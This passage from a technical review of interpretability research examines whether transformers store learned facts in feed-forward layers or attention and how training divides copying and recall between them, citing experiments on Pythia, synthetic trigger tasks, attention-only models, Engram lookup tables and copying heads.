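- Changing "is" to "is not" reduced the prompt's answer by 42 points in the largest Pythia model. It had little effect in the smallest, which still tended to favour the city that the prompt had ruled out.
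- Adding 128 tokens about plant cells between the statement and the question raised the prompt's answer from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8b, but lowered it by 39 points in one Ministral model.

Pythia-2.8b gave the prompt's answer 92.5% of the time, but only 40.7% of the time when the text about plant cells was moved in front of the false statement. Fouilhé and colleagues note that this is hard to explain if induction heads simply favour recent text, because the move put the false statement right before the question.

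Post-training had no consistent effect. It made learned answers less common in Qwen3 on average, but more common in the instruction-tuned versions of Ministral. With this much variation, a head that looks like a memory head with one template may not be a memory head with a different template.

At the last position, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers in every model family. Earlier layers may still affect the outcome by changing the vector at the subject's name.

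### How attention can suppress feed-forward recall

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found evidence of such an early effect in models that process both text and images. Each prompt stated a false fact in text, then asked about a person, building or artwork, which the prompt either named or showed in a picture. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the learned answer 2% of the time if the prompt named the building and 83% of the time if it showed a picture. This gap varied widely between models and kinds of fact, and Gemma-3-27B showed little or none.

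In three models, preventing the name's tokens from attending to the false statement made the learned answer much more likely. Most of this shift disappeared when the test was repeated with the feed-forward outputs at the name held at their values from the normal run. Attention to the false statement must therefore affect the answer largely by changing the feed-forward outputs at the name.

Paraselli and colleagues conclude that attention suppresses recall in the feed-forward layers. The feed-forward outputs they held fixed came from a run in which the name could attend to the false statement, so those outputs might instead have contained the prompt's answer. But removing these layers changed the model's preference relatively little when the prompt gave a name, which favours suppression.

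For pictures, blocking attention to the false statement had little effect, while removing feed-forward layers at the picture's tokens moved the model's answer towards the one in the prompt. The researchers suggest that the model identifies what a picture shows too late for attention to suppress recall. When they inserted the picture's vectors from later blocks into the first block, the model gave the learned answer less often, at nearly the same rate as for names.

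This restores part of the simple division, in which feed-forward layers supply the learned answer and attention controls whether they do. But it doesn't show that the feed-forward weights contain the fact, because a later attention head might retrieve the fact using the feed-forward output as a cue.

### Separating storage from delivery

An experiment could separate these possibilities by changing what the weights have learned while keeping the prompt the same. Researchers would train two copies of a model, from the same starting weights, on text about invented landmarks. The text would be the same for both copies except for the location of a certain tower, which would be Denver for one copy and Austin for the other. Both copies would use the same fixed embeddings.

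The researchers would then combine the feed-forward weights of the Denver copy with the attention weights of the Austin copy, and give this model a prompt that places the tower in Boston. "Boston" would come from the prompt, "Denver" from the feed-forward weights and "Austin" from the attention weights. If a memory head promoted "Denver", it would be passing on a fact stored in the feed-forward layers. If it promoted "Austin", the fact would be in the attention weights, though not necessarily in that head.

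The three logits would need separate measurements, because a head that only lowers "Boston" would otherwise look like a source of the learned answer. The test should also cover several question wordings, single sentences and paragraphs, since the same head can raise the prompt's answer in some contexts and the learned answer in others. And the combined model would have to recall one of the two learned cities when the prompt doesn't mention Boston. If it recalled neither, the two sets of weights might not work together, and the test wouldn't show where the fact was stored.

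## How training assigns work to each kind of layer

Before training, both kinds of layer have random weights and no particular function. Nichani and colleagues' theorem shows that attention could store many of the facts that feed-forward layers seem to store. If trained models still divide the work in similar ways, training is the likely cause. One kind of layer may learn an association sooner, and once the model uses it to predict well, the error that would have trained the other layers to store it disappears.

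### Common pairs before copying

Bietti and colleagues studied the order of learning with their synthetic sequences, in which each trigger token is always followed by a token specific to that sequence. The other tokens follow fixed statistics taken from pairs of neighbouring characters in Shakespeare. A model can therefore predict most tokens from the current token alone, but it needs earlier tokens in the sequence to predict what follows a trigger.

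In a simplified two-block model with embeddings frozen at random values and a single linear feed-forward layer, the feed-forward layer learned the fixed pair statistics quickly, while the induction circuit took longer to form.

When Bietti and colleagues delayed the training of some matrices until step 300, the QK circuits in the induction circuit learned nothing until the induction head's OV circuit had begun to learn. The OV circuit could learn the right associations by itself, even while attention was spread almost evenly over the text.

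The softmax explains why. If a head's score for position j rises slightly, the head's output changes in proportion to

Aᵢⱼ (W_OV xⱼ − headᵢ)

The bracket is the difference between what the head would write if it attended only to position j and what it writes now. Until the OV circuit writes something useful, attending to a different position doesn't reliably improve the prediction, so training provides little signal about where to attend. The OV circuit can start learning before attention is precise. When the right continuation is "Sally", that name is already somewhere in the text, so even an average over all positions contains more of "Sally" than usual.

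Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, proved that training order matters for a model with one attention head that has to detect whether a sequence contains a certain symbol. If the attention weights are trained first for one step, no later training of the output weights alone can solve the task for every symbol. Training succeeds if the output weights are trained for one step, then the attention weights for one step, and then the output weights to the end. But these output weights include the head's value matrix, so the proof is about what a head writes and where it attends, and doesn't show that feed-forward layers learn before attention layers.

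How a model represents position also affects what its attention learns. In *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, Wang and Sato (2025) trained two-block models on sequences of 256 tokens. When the model added a position vector to each token, as GPT-2 does, the previous-token head had to learn a separate link for every position, and it failed to learn most of those beyond position 128. When the model instead encoded positions relative to the current token, the head learned more than 90% of the links it needed.

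### A trigger with a noisy answer

In Bietti and colleagues' sequences, a model should predict each token either from the fixed statistics or by copying, but in real text both methods often give a plausible next word. After "John gave a book to", the next word could be "Mary", copied from earlier in the text, or "the", which often follows "to". Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) built this conflict into a synthetic task in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*.

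Their vocabulary has 65 ordinary tokens and one noise token, which plays the part of "the". One ordinary token, q, is the trigger in every sequence. To generate a sequence, they

1. choose a correct answer c at random from the 65 ordinary tokens,
2. generate text from the Shakespeare pair statistics, except that each q is followed by c with probability 1 − α and by the noise token with probability α,
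3. end the sequence with q, and ask the model for the next token.

Since c changes from one sequence to the next, the model has to find it in the text. The noise token is always the same, so the model can learn it as a fixed continuation of q.

Chen and colleagues set α to 0.5 and trained a model with two blocks. It learned to give the noise token a probability of about 0.5, matching α. When they removed the second feed-forward layer from the trained model, the probability of the correct answer rose to about 0.98.

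The sum of layer outputs explains how removing a layer can have this effect. Suppose that attention adds 8 to the logit of c, the second feed-forward layer adds 8 to the logit of the noise token, and the other 64 tokens stay at 0. The probability of c is then

e⁸ / (2e⁸ + 64) ≈ 0.49

Without the feed-forward layer, it is

e⁸ / (e⁸ + 65) ≈ 0.98

Attention had specialised. In the second block, it attended to places where c followed the trigger and avoided places where the noise token followed it. A model first trained without noise attended to every token that came after the trigger, but it learned to avoid the same places when Chen and colleagues continued training it with noise.

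The result doesn't apply to feed-forward layers in general, since removing the first one instead made the model predict the noise token with high probability. When the second feed-forward layer was linear, removing either one helped, and removing the first helped more. The design of the layers affects which of them learns the noise, even in a model this small.

Wang and Sato worked out how the two sources add up in a similar model whose weights they set by hand. If the feed-forward layer stores the pair statistics and the induction circuit is precise, the logit of token v after q is approximately

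log P(v after q in training) + s × (share of earlier q's in the prompt followed by v)

where s is the strength of the induction head. Suppose "in" is followed by "the" with probability 0.5 in training and by "Spain" with probability 0.005. The logarithms are −0.7 and −5.3. If every earlier "in" in the prompt was followed by "Spain", the model prefers "Spain" only if s is greater than 4.6. Wang and Sato warn that results from two-block models may not carry over to large ones.

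### Why the feed-forward layer learns the noise token first

In the trigger task, the model predicted the noise token with a probability close to 1 within about five training steps, and only later learned to find c. Chen and colleagues explain this head start with a simpler model that has one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer, both starting from zero. With the 65 ordinary tokens and α = 0.5 from their experiment, the argument runs as follows:

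1. Before training, each of the 66 tokens has a probability of 1/66, or about 0.015. A training step raises a token's score if the token comes next more often than the model predicted.
2. At the last position, the feed-forward layer always receives the trigger. The noise token follows half the time, so the push towards it is about 0.5 − 0.015 = 0.485. Each ordinary token follows in only 0.8% of sequences, so its score falls slightly.
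3. The attention layer spreads its attention evenly at first, so its OV matrix receives an average over the whole sequence. The trigger makes up only about 1/65 of that average, which makes the push to associate it with the noise token about 65 times weaker.
4. Each training batch is a random sample, so every push also contains random error. Chen and colleagues prove that the feed-forward layer's push is reliable after a number of sequences that hardly depends on the size of the vocabulary. For the attention layer, their guarantee requires a number roughly proportional to the vocabulary.

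As the predicted probability of the noise token approaches its true rate, the average error on that token and the resulting gradient in every layer approach zero. The remaining error is on the correct answer, which the feed-forward layer can't predict without attention.

Chen and colleagues call the random error in the gradients a key factor, but their proof only limits how large this error can be. The proof guarantees that the feed-forward layer succeeds with few sequences, but it doesn't prove that attention must fail with the same number. Their formulas suggest that the difference in noise is small at the size of their experiment. For the link from the trigger to the noise token, the variation between sequences is about 1.0 times the average push in the feed-forward layer and 1.2 times in the attention layer. The weaker push in step 3 therefore seems to explain more of the head start than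 the extra noise does.

Chen and colleagues used plain gradient descent, but large language models usually train with optimisers such as Adam, which enlarge the steps for weights with small gradients. With Adam, a gradient that is 65 times smaller need not make learning 65 times slower, and the noise could matter more.

Chen and colleagues' explanation of why attention avoids the noise token relies on a proof that assumes this token is rarer in the sequences than an ordinary token. They say the proof would give the opposite result if the noise token were more common. It therefore doesn't cover the case that motivated the task, the word "the", which is the most common word in English.

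### "Madrid is located in"

Chen and colleagues looked for the same division in the Pythia models, whose developers saved many checkpoints during training. The models learned to predict "the" after a preposition within about ten training steps. In sentences like the one about Mary and John, Pythia-1B began to prefer the correct name only after about 2,000 steps. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appear in Pythia models around step 1,000, so the order resembles that of the synthetic task.

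They then weakened a feed-forward layer with a method that Sharma and colleagues had introduced in 2023. Any matrix is a sum of outer products,

W = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

ordered from the largest strength σ to the smallest. Low-rank truncation keeps only the first few terms. In the last of Pythia-1B's 16 blocks, Chen and colleagues kept 1.25% of the terms in the feed-forward layer's input matrix, or 25 out of 2,048. These are the probabilities of the next word after "Madrid is located in":

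| Next word | Full model | After truncation |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 |

Part of the rise for "Spain" came from the probability that "the" and "a" lost. If all other words had shared it in proportion, each would have become 2.25 times as likely, and "Spain" would have reached 0.18. "Northern" rose by almost exactly this factor. "Spain" reached 0.300, about 1.7 times 0.18, so the truncation also raised it relative to other words.

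Chen and colleagues define a "distributional association" as a prediction that depends only on the last token, such as "the" after "in". They class factual recall as in-context reasoning, because the model has to combine "Madrid" with "located in". Their distributional associations are therefore a small part of learned knowledge, and mostly exclude the facts that feed-forward layers store according to the memory view. So their results don't show that feed-forward layers hold only word statistics and attention holds the facts.

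The truncation also left the feed-forward layers in the other 15 blocks intact. Those layers could still add "Spain" to the vector at "Madrid" for later attention heads to read. The result is evidence that the last feed-forward layer promotes "the" at the end of this prompt, but it doesn't help determine whether attention or earlier feed-forward layers store Madrid's location.

The full model had learned that Madrid is in Spain. It continued the sentence with "the north of Spain", which places Madrid in the right country but the wrong part of it, and it predicted "Spain" directly when the prompt ended with "in the country of".

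Chen and colleagues searched for the layer and amount of truncation that gave the best result on each task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, truncating a late feed-forward layer raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt contained one worked example. With eight examples, truncation lowered Phi-3's accuracy slightly, from 82.7% to 82.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's by 2.2 percentage points. Truncation may therefore correct a problem that more examples also correct, such as a tendency to continue with generic text, rather than improve reasoning.

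### Facts after attention

For facts about individual people, the order of learning is nearly the reverse. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained an eight-block model with 44 million parameters on invented biographies. Each person had a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes, and the test biographies used sentence templates that the model had not seen for that person. Learning had three stages:

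1. The model quickly learned how common each answer was, such as how many people were born in each city.
2. Its performance then stayed the same for a long time. This plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.
3. It finally learned which answer belonged to which person.

Zucchet and colleagues found that during the plateau, the model's attention heads attended more and more to the person's name when the model was about to give an attribute. To test whether this mattered, they saved one model at several points in its training, then trained new models from scratch using the saved model's attention patterns. The new model had no plateau when it used patterns from after the saved model's plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, apparently because the heads at those steps attended mostly to words that indicate the type of attribute.

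The attention equation suggests why a feed-forward layer would have to wait until an attention head puts enough weight on the right position. If we hold the attention pattern fixed, the error signal at position i reaches an earlier position j through a head in proportion to Aᵢⱼ, the weight that i puts on j. Suppose the model gives the wrong birthplace for a person. If the head puts a weight of 0.01 on the last word of the person's name, little of the error signal reaches the feed-forward layers at that word. At a weight of 0.5, 50 times as much reaches them, and they can learn to add the birthplace.

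This is consistent with the trigger task. The feed-forward layer can learn to predict "the" after "in" right away, because its input already contains "in" and the error occurs at the same position. It can learn a person's birthplace only once attention assembles the name and carries the error back. So neither kind of layer always learns first, and the order depends on whether each layer already receives the information it needs.

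The evidence that the facts end up in feed-forward layers is less direct. Zucchet and colleagues rely partly on earlier work with similar tasks. They also found that training on new people quickly destroyed knowledge of the old ones, although the attention patterns hardly changed. A small feed-forward network without attention lost knowledge in much the same way. But stable attention patterns only suggest that the heads still attended to the right places. The heads' output also depends on their OV matrices, which could have changed without much effect on the patterns.

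### Combining weights from two points in training

The weight swap by Nguyen and colleagues, which restored some recall of forgotten random sequences, is one of four possible pairings of attention and feed-forward weights from two moments: the switch to a new set of sequences and the end of training. These are the results on the first set:

| Attention weights | Feed-forward weights | Recall of the first set |
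|---|---|---|
| From the switch | From the switch | Good, especially for common sequences |
| From the end | From the end | Lost |
| From the end | From the switch | Above chance |
| From the switch | From the end | Not reported |

The missing fourth row would show whether attention also stored some of the sequences. If the old attention weights restored recall with the new feed-forward weights, the storage would be shared. If they did not, the case that the feed-forward layer stores the sequences would be much stronger, though a failure could also mean that the new feed-forward weights were no longer compatible with the old attention outputs. The same kind of mismatch could have lowered recall in the third row.

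To examine what attention had learned beyond particular sequences, Nguyen and colleagues copied the model every 50 steps, froze the copy's attention weights and trained only its feed-forward weights on new sequences. Copies from later in training learned the new sequences better, though attention may not explain all of the improvement because their feed-forward weights had also been trained for longer. Copies also learned better when a simple classifier could more easily identify the sequence from the attention output, which suggests that attention had become better at representing any sequence.

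This matches the order in the biographies, where attention first learned to deliver the name. In both cases, a reusable description of the input made it easier for the feed-forward layers to store something new. After the switch, the largest one-layer model memorised some new sequences after seeing them once.

### Testing the order in large models

Bietti and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both froze their models' embeddings at random values. Language models normally learn their embeddings, and Elhage and colleagues showed that embeddings alone can store which token tends to follow which. A large model could therefore store in its embeddings some of the pairs that the feed-forward layer learned in the small models. The truncation of Pythia-1B suggests that a feed-forward layer still stores some of these pairs, but it doesn't show how many.

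The small models also have few layers to divide the work among. In a model with dozens of blocks, an early feed-forward layer can learn to prepare the input for a later attention head while that head is still learning where to attend. Ordinary text also contains many related facts, so learning one can help a model learn another, which isn't true of random bits or invented biographies. In training on ordinary text, a plateau like the one seen with the biographies might occur separately for different kinds of fact and not be visible in the average loss.

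*Time Course MechInterp* (2025) follows such changes in a larger model, tracing which attention heads and feed-forward layers contribute to factual answers in successive snapshots of OLMo-7B. This can show when a component becomes active, but a feed-forward layer may become active late either because the attention layers had to learn first or because it learned a rarer fact. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the order in which the layers learn, for example by supplying trained attention patterns from the start, and then check whether the same facts ended up in different weights.

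*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) applies the method of combining weights to pretrained language models. It inserts selected weights from a fine-tuned copy into the original model, and can do so at individual token positions. This can help to determine whether a feed-forward layer recalls a new fact, such as the election of Pope Leo XIV, at the last token or attention brings it from an earlier position. But fine-tuning starts with attention heads that already attend to the relevant positions, so it may favour storing facts in feed-forward layers, even if the original training stored some facts in attention while those heads were still forming.

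## Models with one kind of layer frozen, removed or replaced

If feed-forward layers hold facts only because they can learn them sooner, a model without working feed-forward layers should store its facts elsewhere. Researchers have tested this by training models from scratch with one kind of layer frozen at its random starting weights, removed, or replaced with a new component that can do part of its job. Unlike ablation, these experiments let the rest of the network adapt during training, so they are a better guide to what a model needs.

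### Freezing one kind of layer

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained four versions of a small Llama-style model. The standard version trains all the weights. The second keeps the feed-forward layers at their random starting weights. The third keeps the query and key matrices at their random starting weights and trains the rest of the model. The fourth replaces the attention pattern with a fixed random mixture of positions that is the same for every text.

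One of their tasks tests retrieval from the prompt. The model reads up to 30 random pairs of tokens, followed by the first token of one pair, and has to give the second. Another tests memorisation. During training the model has to learn 262,144 arbitrary associations. Each has one of 512 possible answers, so it takes 9 bits to store.

| Version | Retrieval accuracy | Memorisation accuracy | Trainable parameters (memorisation) | Bits stored per trainable parameter |
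|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 100% | 790,400 | 2.98 |
| Frozen feed-forward layers | 100% | 19% | 394,880 | 1.13 |
| Frozen query and key matrices | 97% | 69% | 724,352 | 2.25 |
| Fixed random mixing | 11% | 67% | 724,736 | 2.18 |

Retrieval works perfectly with random feed-forward layers, but it gets much worse when the attention pattern can't depend on the text. Memorisation declines most when the feed-forward layers can't be trained. These results fit the usual view that attention layers retrieve information from the text and feed-forward layers store what the model memorises.

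The memorisation accuracies exaggerate the difference, because freezing the feed-forward layers also removes half of the trainable parameters. Per parameter (last column), the version with frozen feed-forward layers still stores only about half as much as the other two altered versions, and less than half as much as the standard model. The standard model's figure of 2.98 could be too low, since it got every association right and may have had room for more. However, a frozen feed-forward layer, unlike a missing one, still adds the output of a random function to the residual stream, which the trained layers have to compensate for.

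Attention also matters for memorisation. Freezing the query and key matrices removed only 8% of the trainable parameters, but accuracy fell by 31 percentage points. Dong and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of layer work together to store knowledge, though attention may not itself hold any of the associations. A model with 790,400 parameters is too small to have a separate embedding for each of 262,144 inputs, so each input must consist of several tokens, which attention has to combine before a later layer can look up the answer. Attention to the wrong tokens would therefore reduce memorisation even if the feed-forward layers stored all the associations.

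The 97% retrieval accuracy with frozen query and key matrices is more surprising, because these matrices determine where a head attends. But a head's score for a pair of positions is xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, and training can still change the vectors xᵢ and xⱼ. If a random W_QK compares one direction in the current vector with another direction in earlier vectors, the embeddings and earlier layers can learn to write matching information in those two directions. Dong and colleagues found a working induction circuit in this version, with a previous-token head in the first layer and a head in the second that attended to the right answer. But its accuracy fell sooner than the standard model's as the number of pairs grew.

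It also did well on ordinary text. On a set of educational web pages, its loss was 3.16 nats per token, compared with 3.05 for the standard model and 4.08 for random mixing. So leaving the query and key matrices untrained hurts a model much less than making its attention independent of the text.

The version with random mixing did well enough on some tasks. It added ten-digit numbers with 100% accuracy and classified reviews as positive or negative slightly more accurately than the standard model did. Neither task requires the model to find something whose position changes from one text to the next, because each digit in the addition task is always in the same place and a review's sentiment depends mostly on which words it contains.

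### Storage without feed-forward layers

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, removed the feed-forward layers. They trained models on invented biographies of between ten thousand and ten million people, with randomly chosen details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They used a model's loss on the names and details to calculate how much information it must have stored.

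For example, a birthplace chosen at random from 200 cities carries log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. A model that gives the right city a probability of 1/4 is missing log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so it has stored about 5.6 bits. Adding up the bits stored for each fact and dividing by the number of parameters gives the model's capacity in bits per parameter.

GPT-2 models of many shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter when the training text stated each fact 1,000 times, usually in different words. Models without feed-forward layers stored about as much per parameter. This is strong evidence against the claim that only feed-forward layers can hold facts, and it fits the theorem that attention can also store facts at a near-optimal rate.

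A model without feed-forward layers can store as much per parameter and still store less per block, because each block has fewer parameters. The smallest GPT-2 has about 85 million parameters in its blocks, of which 28 million are in attention. At 2 bits per parameter, removing the feed-forward layers would reduce the blocks' capacity from about 170 million bits to 57 million. The model would need three times as many blocks, or wider ones, to make up the difference.

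When Allen-Zhu and Li only shrank the feed-forward layers, to a quarter of their usual size, capacity per parameter stayed the same. The smaller layers have 2d² of each block's 6d² parameters, or a third. If attention stored nothing, they would have to hold about 6 bits per parameter, again leaving out the embeddings, but no complete model in the study stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter. Attention therefore probably held a substantial share of the facts, even though feed-forward layers were available.

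The kind of layer mattered more when the text stated each fact only 100 times. The standard GPT-2 models then stored about 1 bit per parameter, and models without feed-forward layers stored less than two thirds of that. Shrinking the feed-forward layers to a quarter of their usual size still made almost no difference. Some feed-forward capacity in each block evidently helps a model learn quickly, but most of it isn't needed for this.

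Allen-Zhu and Li point out that the result for 100 exposures also describes rare facts in a long training run. A crawl of the web might state the capital of the United States a million times and an obscure author's birthplace a few dozen times. Attention layers could store the first fact as well as feed-forward layers do, but the second much less well. At 100 exposures, the gated feed-forward layer that most recent models use also stored up to 1.3 times less than GPT-2's ordinary version, which Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to less stable training.

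*A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) removes the feed-forward layers from models trained on ordinary text, rather than on invented biographies, which consist almost entirely of facts to memorise. With the number of blocks unchanged, this raised the loss by 0.47 nats per token, so the model gave the right token about 1.6 times less probability on average. Much of this increase could be due to the model's smaller size, so the study also compares models matched for parameters and for computation.

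The remaining gap was mostly on tokens that the preceding text does little to help predict, where only learned knowledge can improve the prediction. The paper predicted in advance a gap of 0.02 to 0.05 nats on another collection of web text, and the measured gap was 0.040, or about 4% in probability. So attention-only models are at a disadvantage where the memory view implies they should be, but it is small. The paper also reports that without feed-forward layers, storage moves to other weights. Unlike the earlier models with persistent vectors, these models had no special learned entries in attention to replace the missing layers.

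### Feed-forward layers built to hold chosen facts

Researchers can put known facts into a feed-forward layer and see whether a model uses them, rather than remove such layers and see whether facts survive. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) calculate the weights of such a layer directly. The first part turns each input, such as a vector for a landmark, into a short code. The second part expands the code into an output vector that gives the right answer the highest score.

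Researchers replaced the fact-storing layer in single-block Transformers with one that held different facts. Without further training, the model gave the new answers accurately, and its loss on tokens unrelated to the facts rose by only about 3%.

*MLPs are Hebbians* describes a similar experiment with sentences about books and their authors. A one-block model learned to answer through a frozen feed-forward layer that already held the facts. The researchers then trained a separate layer on a list with 10% of the facts changed and swapped it in. The score combined accuracy on the changed facts, the unchanged facts and paraphrased questions. Swapping the layer scored 0.999 out of 1, while the best existing editing method scored 0.550. Perplexity on the rest of the text rose by 2%.

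This is better evidence about storage than a successful ROME edit, which might only outweigh a fact stored elsewhere. If the attention layer had also learned many of the original facts, some of the old answers would probably have survived the swap. But the feed-forward layer supplied the right answers from the start, so little error was left for attention to learn them from. The experiment shows that a feed-forward layer can be a model's only store of certain facts, and that attention can learn to use it as one. It can't show that training would produce this arrangement if both layers began with random weights.

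The same paper explains why a layer that stores a fact may still fail to supply it. The margin of a fact is the score of the right answer minus the score of the best wrong one. If those scores are 1.0 and 0.9, the margin is 0.1. The layer then gives the right answer when it receives exactly the right input, but a disturbance that shifts the margin by more than 0.1 can change the answer. Attention causes such disturbances because it mixes some of the surrounding tokens into the vector it passes to the layer.

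To test this, the researchers inserted feed-forward layers of increasing width into a frozen attention-only block. A layer stored the whole list as soon as its smallest margin was above zero. The complete model became accurate only with wider layers, whose smallest margin was well above zero. A layer's weights can therefore store more facts than the model can recall, especially in long prompts, which contain more irrelevant tokens.

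### A lookup table beside the feed-forward layers

Recent models go further and give learned knowledge a component of its own. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, added a module called Engram to mixture-of-experts models. It stores learned vectors for short runs of tokens and retrieves them by exact match. At the last token of "The Space Needle", it works as follows:

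1. It takes the last two tokens, "Space Needle", and the last three, "The Space Needle". Variants such as different capitalisations count as the same token.
2. Eight hash functions turn each phrase into eight row numbers, one in each of eight tables. A hash function always gives the same number for the same phrase. Two phrases may share a row in one table, but they are very unlikely to share all eight.
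3. The module joins the retrieved rows into one vector e, and two learned matrices turn e into a vector k for matching and a vector v for writing.
4. It compares k with the residual stream h to compute a gate between 0 and 1, and adds v to the stream in proportion.

The gate is

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−h · k / √d))

with h and k first normalised to a standard size. If the scaled match is 2, the module adds 0.88v. If it is −2, the module adds only 0.12v. The gate lets the rest of the text reduce the effect of a phrase that means something else in context. In the trained model, it opened mostly at the ends of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

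Related inputs can activate the same feed-forward neurons, but the model looks up an Engram row only by the exact phrase. It can find the row for "Space Needle" from that name but not from "the famous tower in Seattle", unless the model itself has produced the name.

Cheng and colleagues compared two models that each have 26.7 billion parameters and use 3.8 billion per token. One of them has 5.7 billion of its parameters in Engram tables instead of experts. When they switched off the tables' output after training, this model kept 29 to 44% of its scores on tests of factual knowledge, but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. They conclude that the tables are the model's main store of learned knowledge.

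They also caution that the model never had to work without the tables during training, so switching them off gives later layers unfamiliar input and may damage abilities that don't depend on stored facts. They therefore concentrate on the two kinds of test with the clearest results.

On TriviaQA, the Engram model answered 50.7% of questions correctly with its tables and about 15%, or 29% of that score, with them disabled. The model that never had tables scored 48.8%, so experts can supply nearly all of these answers in a model trained without tables. Adding the tables changed which component the answers depended on much more than it changed how many answers were correct. On PopQA, a test of facts about lesser-known people and things, the two models scored 19.2% and 19.4%. The gains were larger on some tests of reasoning.

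The switch-off test also doesn't prove that the tables contain the facts. A row for "Space Needle" could simply identify the landmark, as an entity cell does, and later experts could then add "Seattle". Switching off the tables would prevent recall even though the experts still held the fact. Cheng and colleagues' own analysis gives this some support. At the ends of names, the vectors in the fifth block of the Engram model were most similar to those in about the twelfth block of the other model. They infer that the tables relieve early layers of having to put names together, and recognising a name is useful whether or not the row also holds facts about it.

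The tables seem to affect attention as well. When the two models had the same loss before training on long texts, the Engram model found several separate items in a long text with 97.0% accuracy, compared with 84.2% for the other model. Cheng and colleagues suggest that attention heads no longer have to use capacity on short phrases. The Engram model was slightly less accurate at finding a single item (97.6% compared with 100%).

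### Rare facts in production models

DeepSeek's released model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash includes two Engram modules, which look up runs of two, three and four tokens in tables and have 196 billion parameters in total (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set every row of these tables to zero, and did the same in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose n-gram embedding works similarly.

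| Model | Test | Score with tables | Score with rows set to zero | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | PopQA | 52.4% | 15.6% | 30% |
| | TriviaQA | 82.8% | 68.4% | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | PopQA | 39.6% | 26.7% | 67% |
| | TriviaQA | 75.4% | 65.7% | 87% |

Without the tables, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept 83% of its TriviaQA score, compared with 29% for the earlier Engram model. The sharp split in the earlier model is therefore not a general property of the design. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash can still answer most TriviaQA questions, presumably from knowledge in its attention and expert weights, but it depends heavily on the tables for the less familiar subjects in PopQA. Without them, its PopQA answers were well formed but factually wrong.

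One test question was who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, a little-known novel. The gate in the first module was nearly closed at "The" and most open at the three tokens that make up "Pianoplayers". With the full tables, the model correctly answered Anthony Burgess. After Chen and colleagues compressed the tables to about one bit per number, it answered Ellen Gilchrist. Over the whole test, the compression lowered accuracy by 6.2 percentage points for the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 for the most popular quarter.

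*EngramEdit* (2026) describes a method that changes a model's factual answers by updating table entries. Disabling the updates for one fact almost completely undid that edit, and on average the model again favoured the original answer. Disabling the same number of unrelated updates had no effect on the edit. As with ROME, a successful edit doesn't show where the original fact was stored.

### A built-in copying head

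Copying can move to a new component too. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a copying head to the output of models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The head compares the current position with every earlier one, much as an attention head does, and gives each position j a weight αⱼ. But it has no OV matrix. It gives the weight directly to the token at that position, so the probability of copying token v is the sum of the weights wherever v occurs:

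p_copy(v) = Σ αⱼ over all positions j with token v

The final prediction mixes this with the model's ordinary output:

p(v) = (1 − λ) p_model(v) + λ p_copy(v)

The model computes a new λ at each position, and can set it close to zero when there is nothing useful to copy. Suppose that after "Aunt Sally called. Aunt", the copying head puts a weight of 0.9 on "Sally", the ordinary output gives "Sally" a probability of 0.1, and λ is 0.8. The final probability of "Sally" is then 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74.

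Godey and Artzi counted the induction heads in their largest models with the usual test, in which a sequence of random tokens appears twice. When the two copies totaled 128 tokens, the models with a copying head had 4 induction heads and ordinary models had 13 to 15, yet the models with a copying head repeated the sequences better. With 2,048 tokens, the ordinary model with full attention did worse than random guessing on the second half, while its counterpart with a copying head was almost perfect.

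The ordinary models evidently had the capacity for more induction heads than a model needs when another component can copy. The models with a copying head probably formed fewer because, once that head predicted repeated tokens well, little error remained to train induction heads for the same job.

This is still consistent with the view that attention does the copying, because the copying head, like attention, finds a position by comparing vectors and then passes on what is there. Its ability to copy from far back in the text was clearest in models whose ordinary attention could see only the last 256 tokens. When these models had to find a seven-digit number in texts of up to 64,000 tokens, the copying head raised their accuracy from 14.3% to 99.4%. The four remaining induction heads might handle inexact matches or copy things other than tokens, but the test with random tokens can't detect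 either.

Models with a copying head also learned faster and did better on most other tests. Godey and Artzi argue that the ordinary output layer loses most of the training signal on its way back to the rest of the model, and that the copying head provides a second route. Their experiments suggest that this route, rather than other heads no longer having to copy, explains most of the benefit. When they blocked the signal along it, most of the benefit disappeared. Models that read single bytes didn't benefit either, because their vocabulary is so small that the output layer doesn't have this problem.

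### Capacity and preference

Attention's role in copying is more firmly fixed than feed-forward layers' role as memory. In a standard Transformer, only attention can copy from an arbitrary place in a text. Training can affect which heads copy, but it can't make feed-forward layers do this copying alone.

Facts are not tied to feed-forward layers in the same way, since attention-only models store as much factual information per parameter as models with feed-forward layers when they see each fact often enough. For facts, the division reflects where training tends to store them, and this tendency is strongest when examples are scarce. It could still matter a great deal in practice, because most of the people, places and books in a model's training text appear only rarely.

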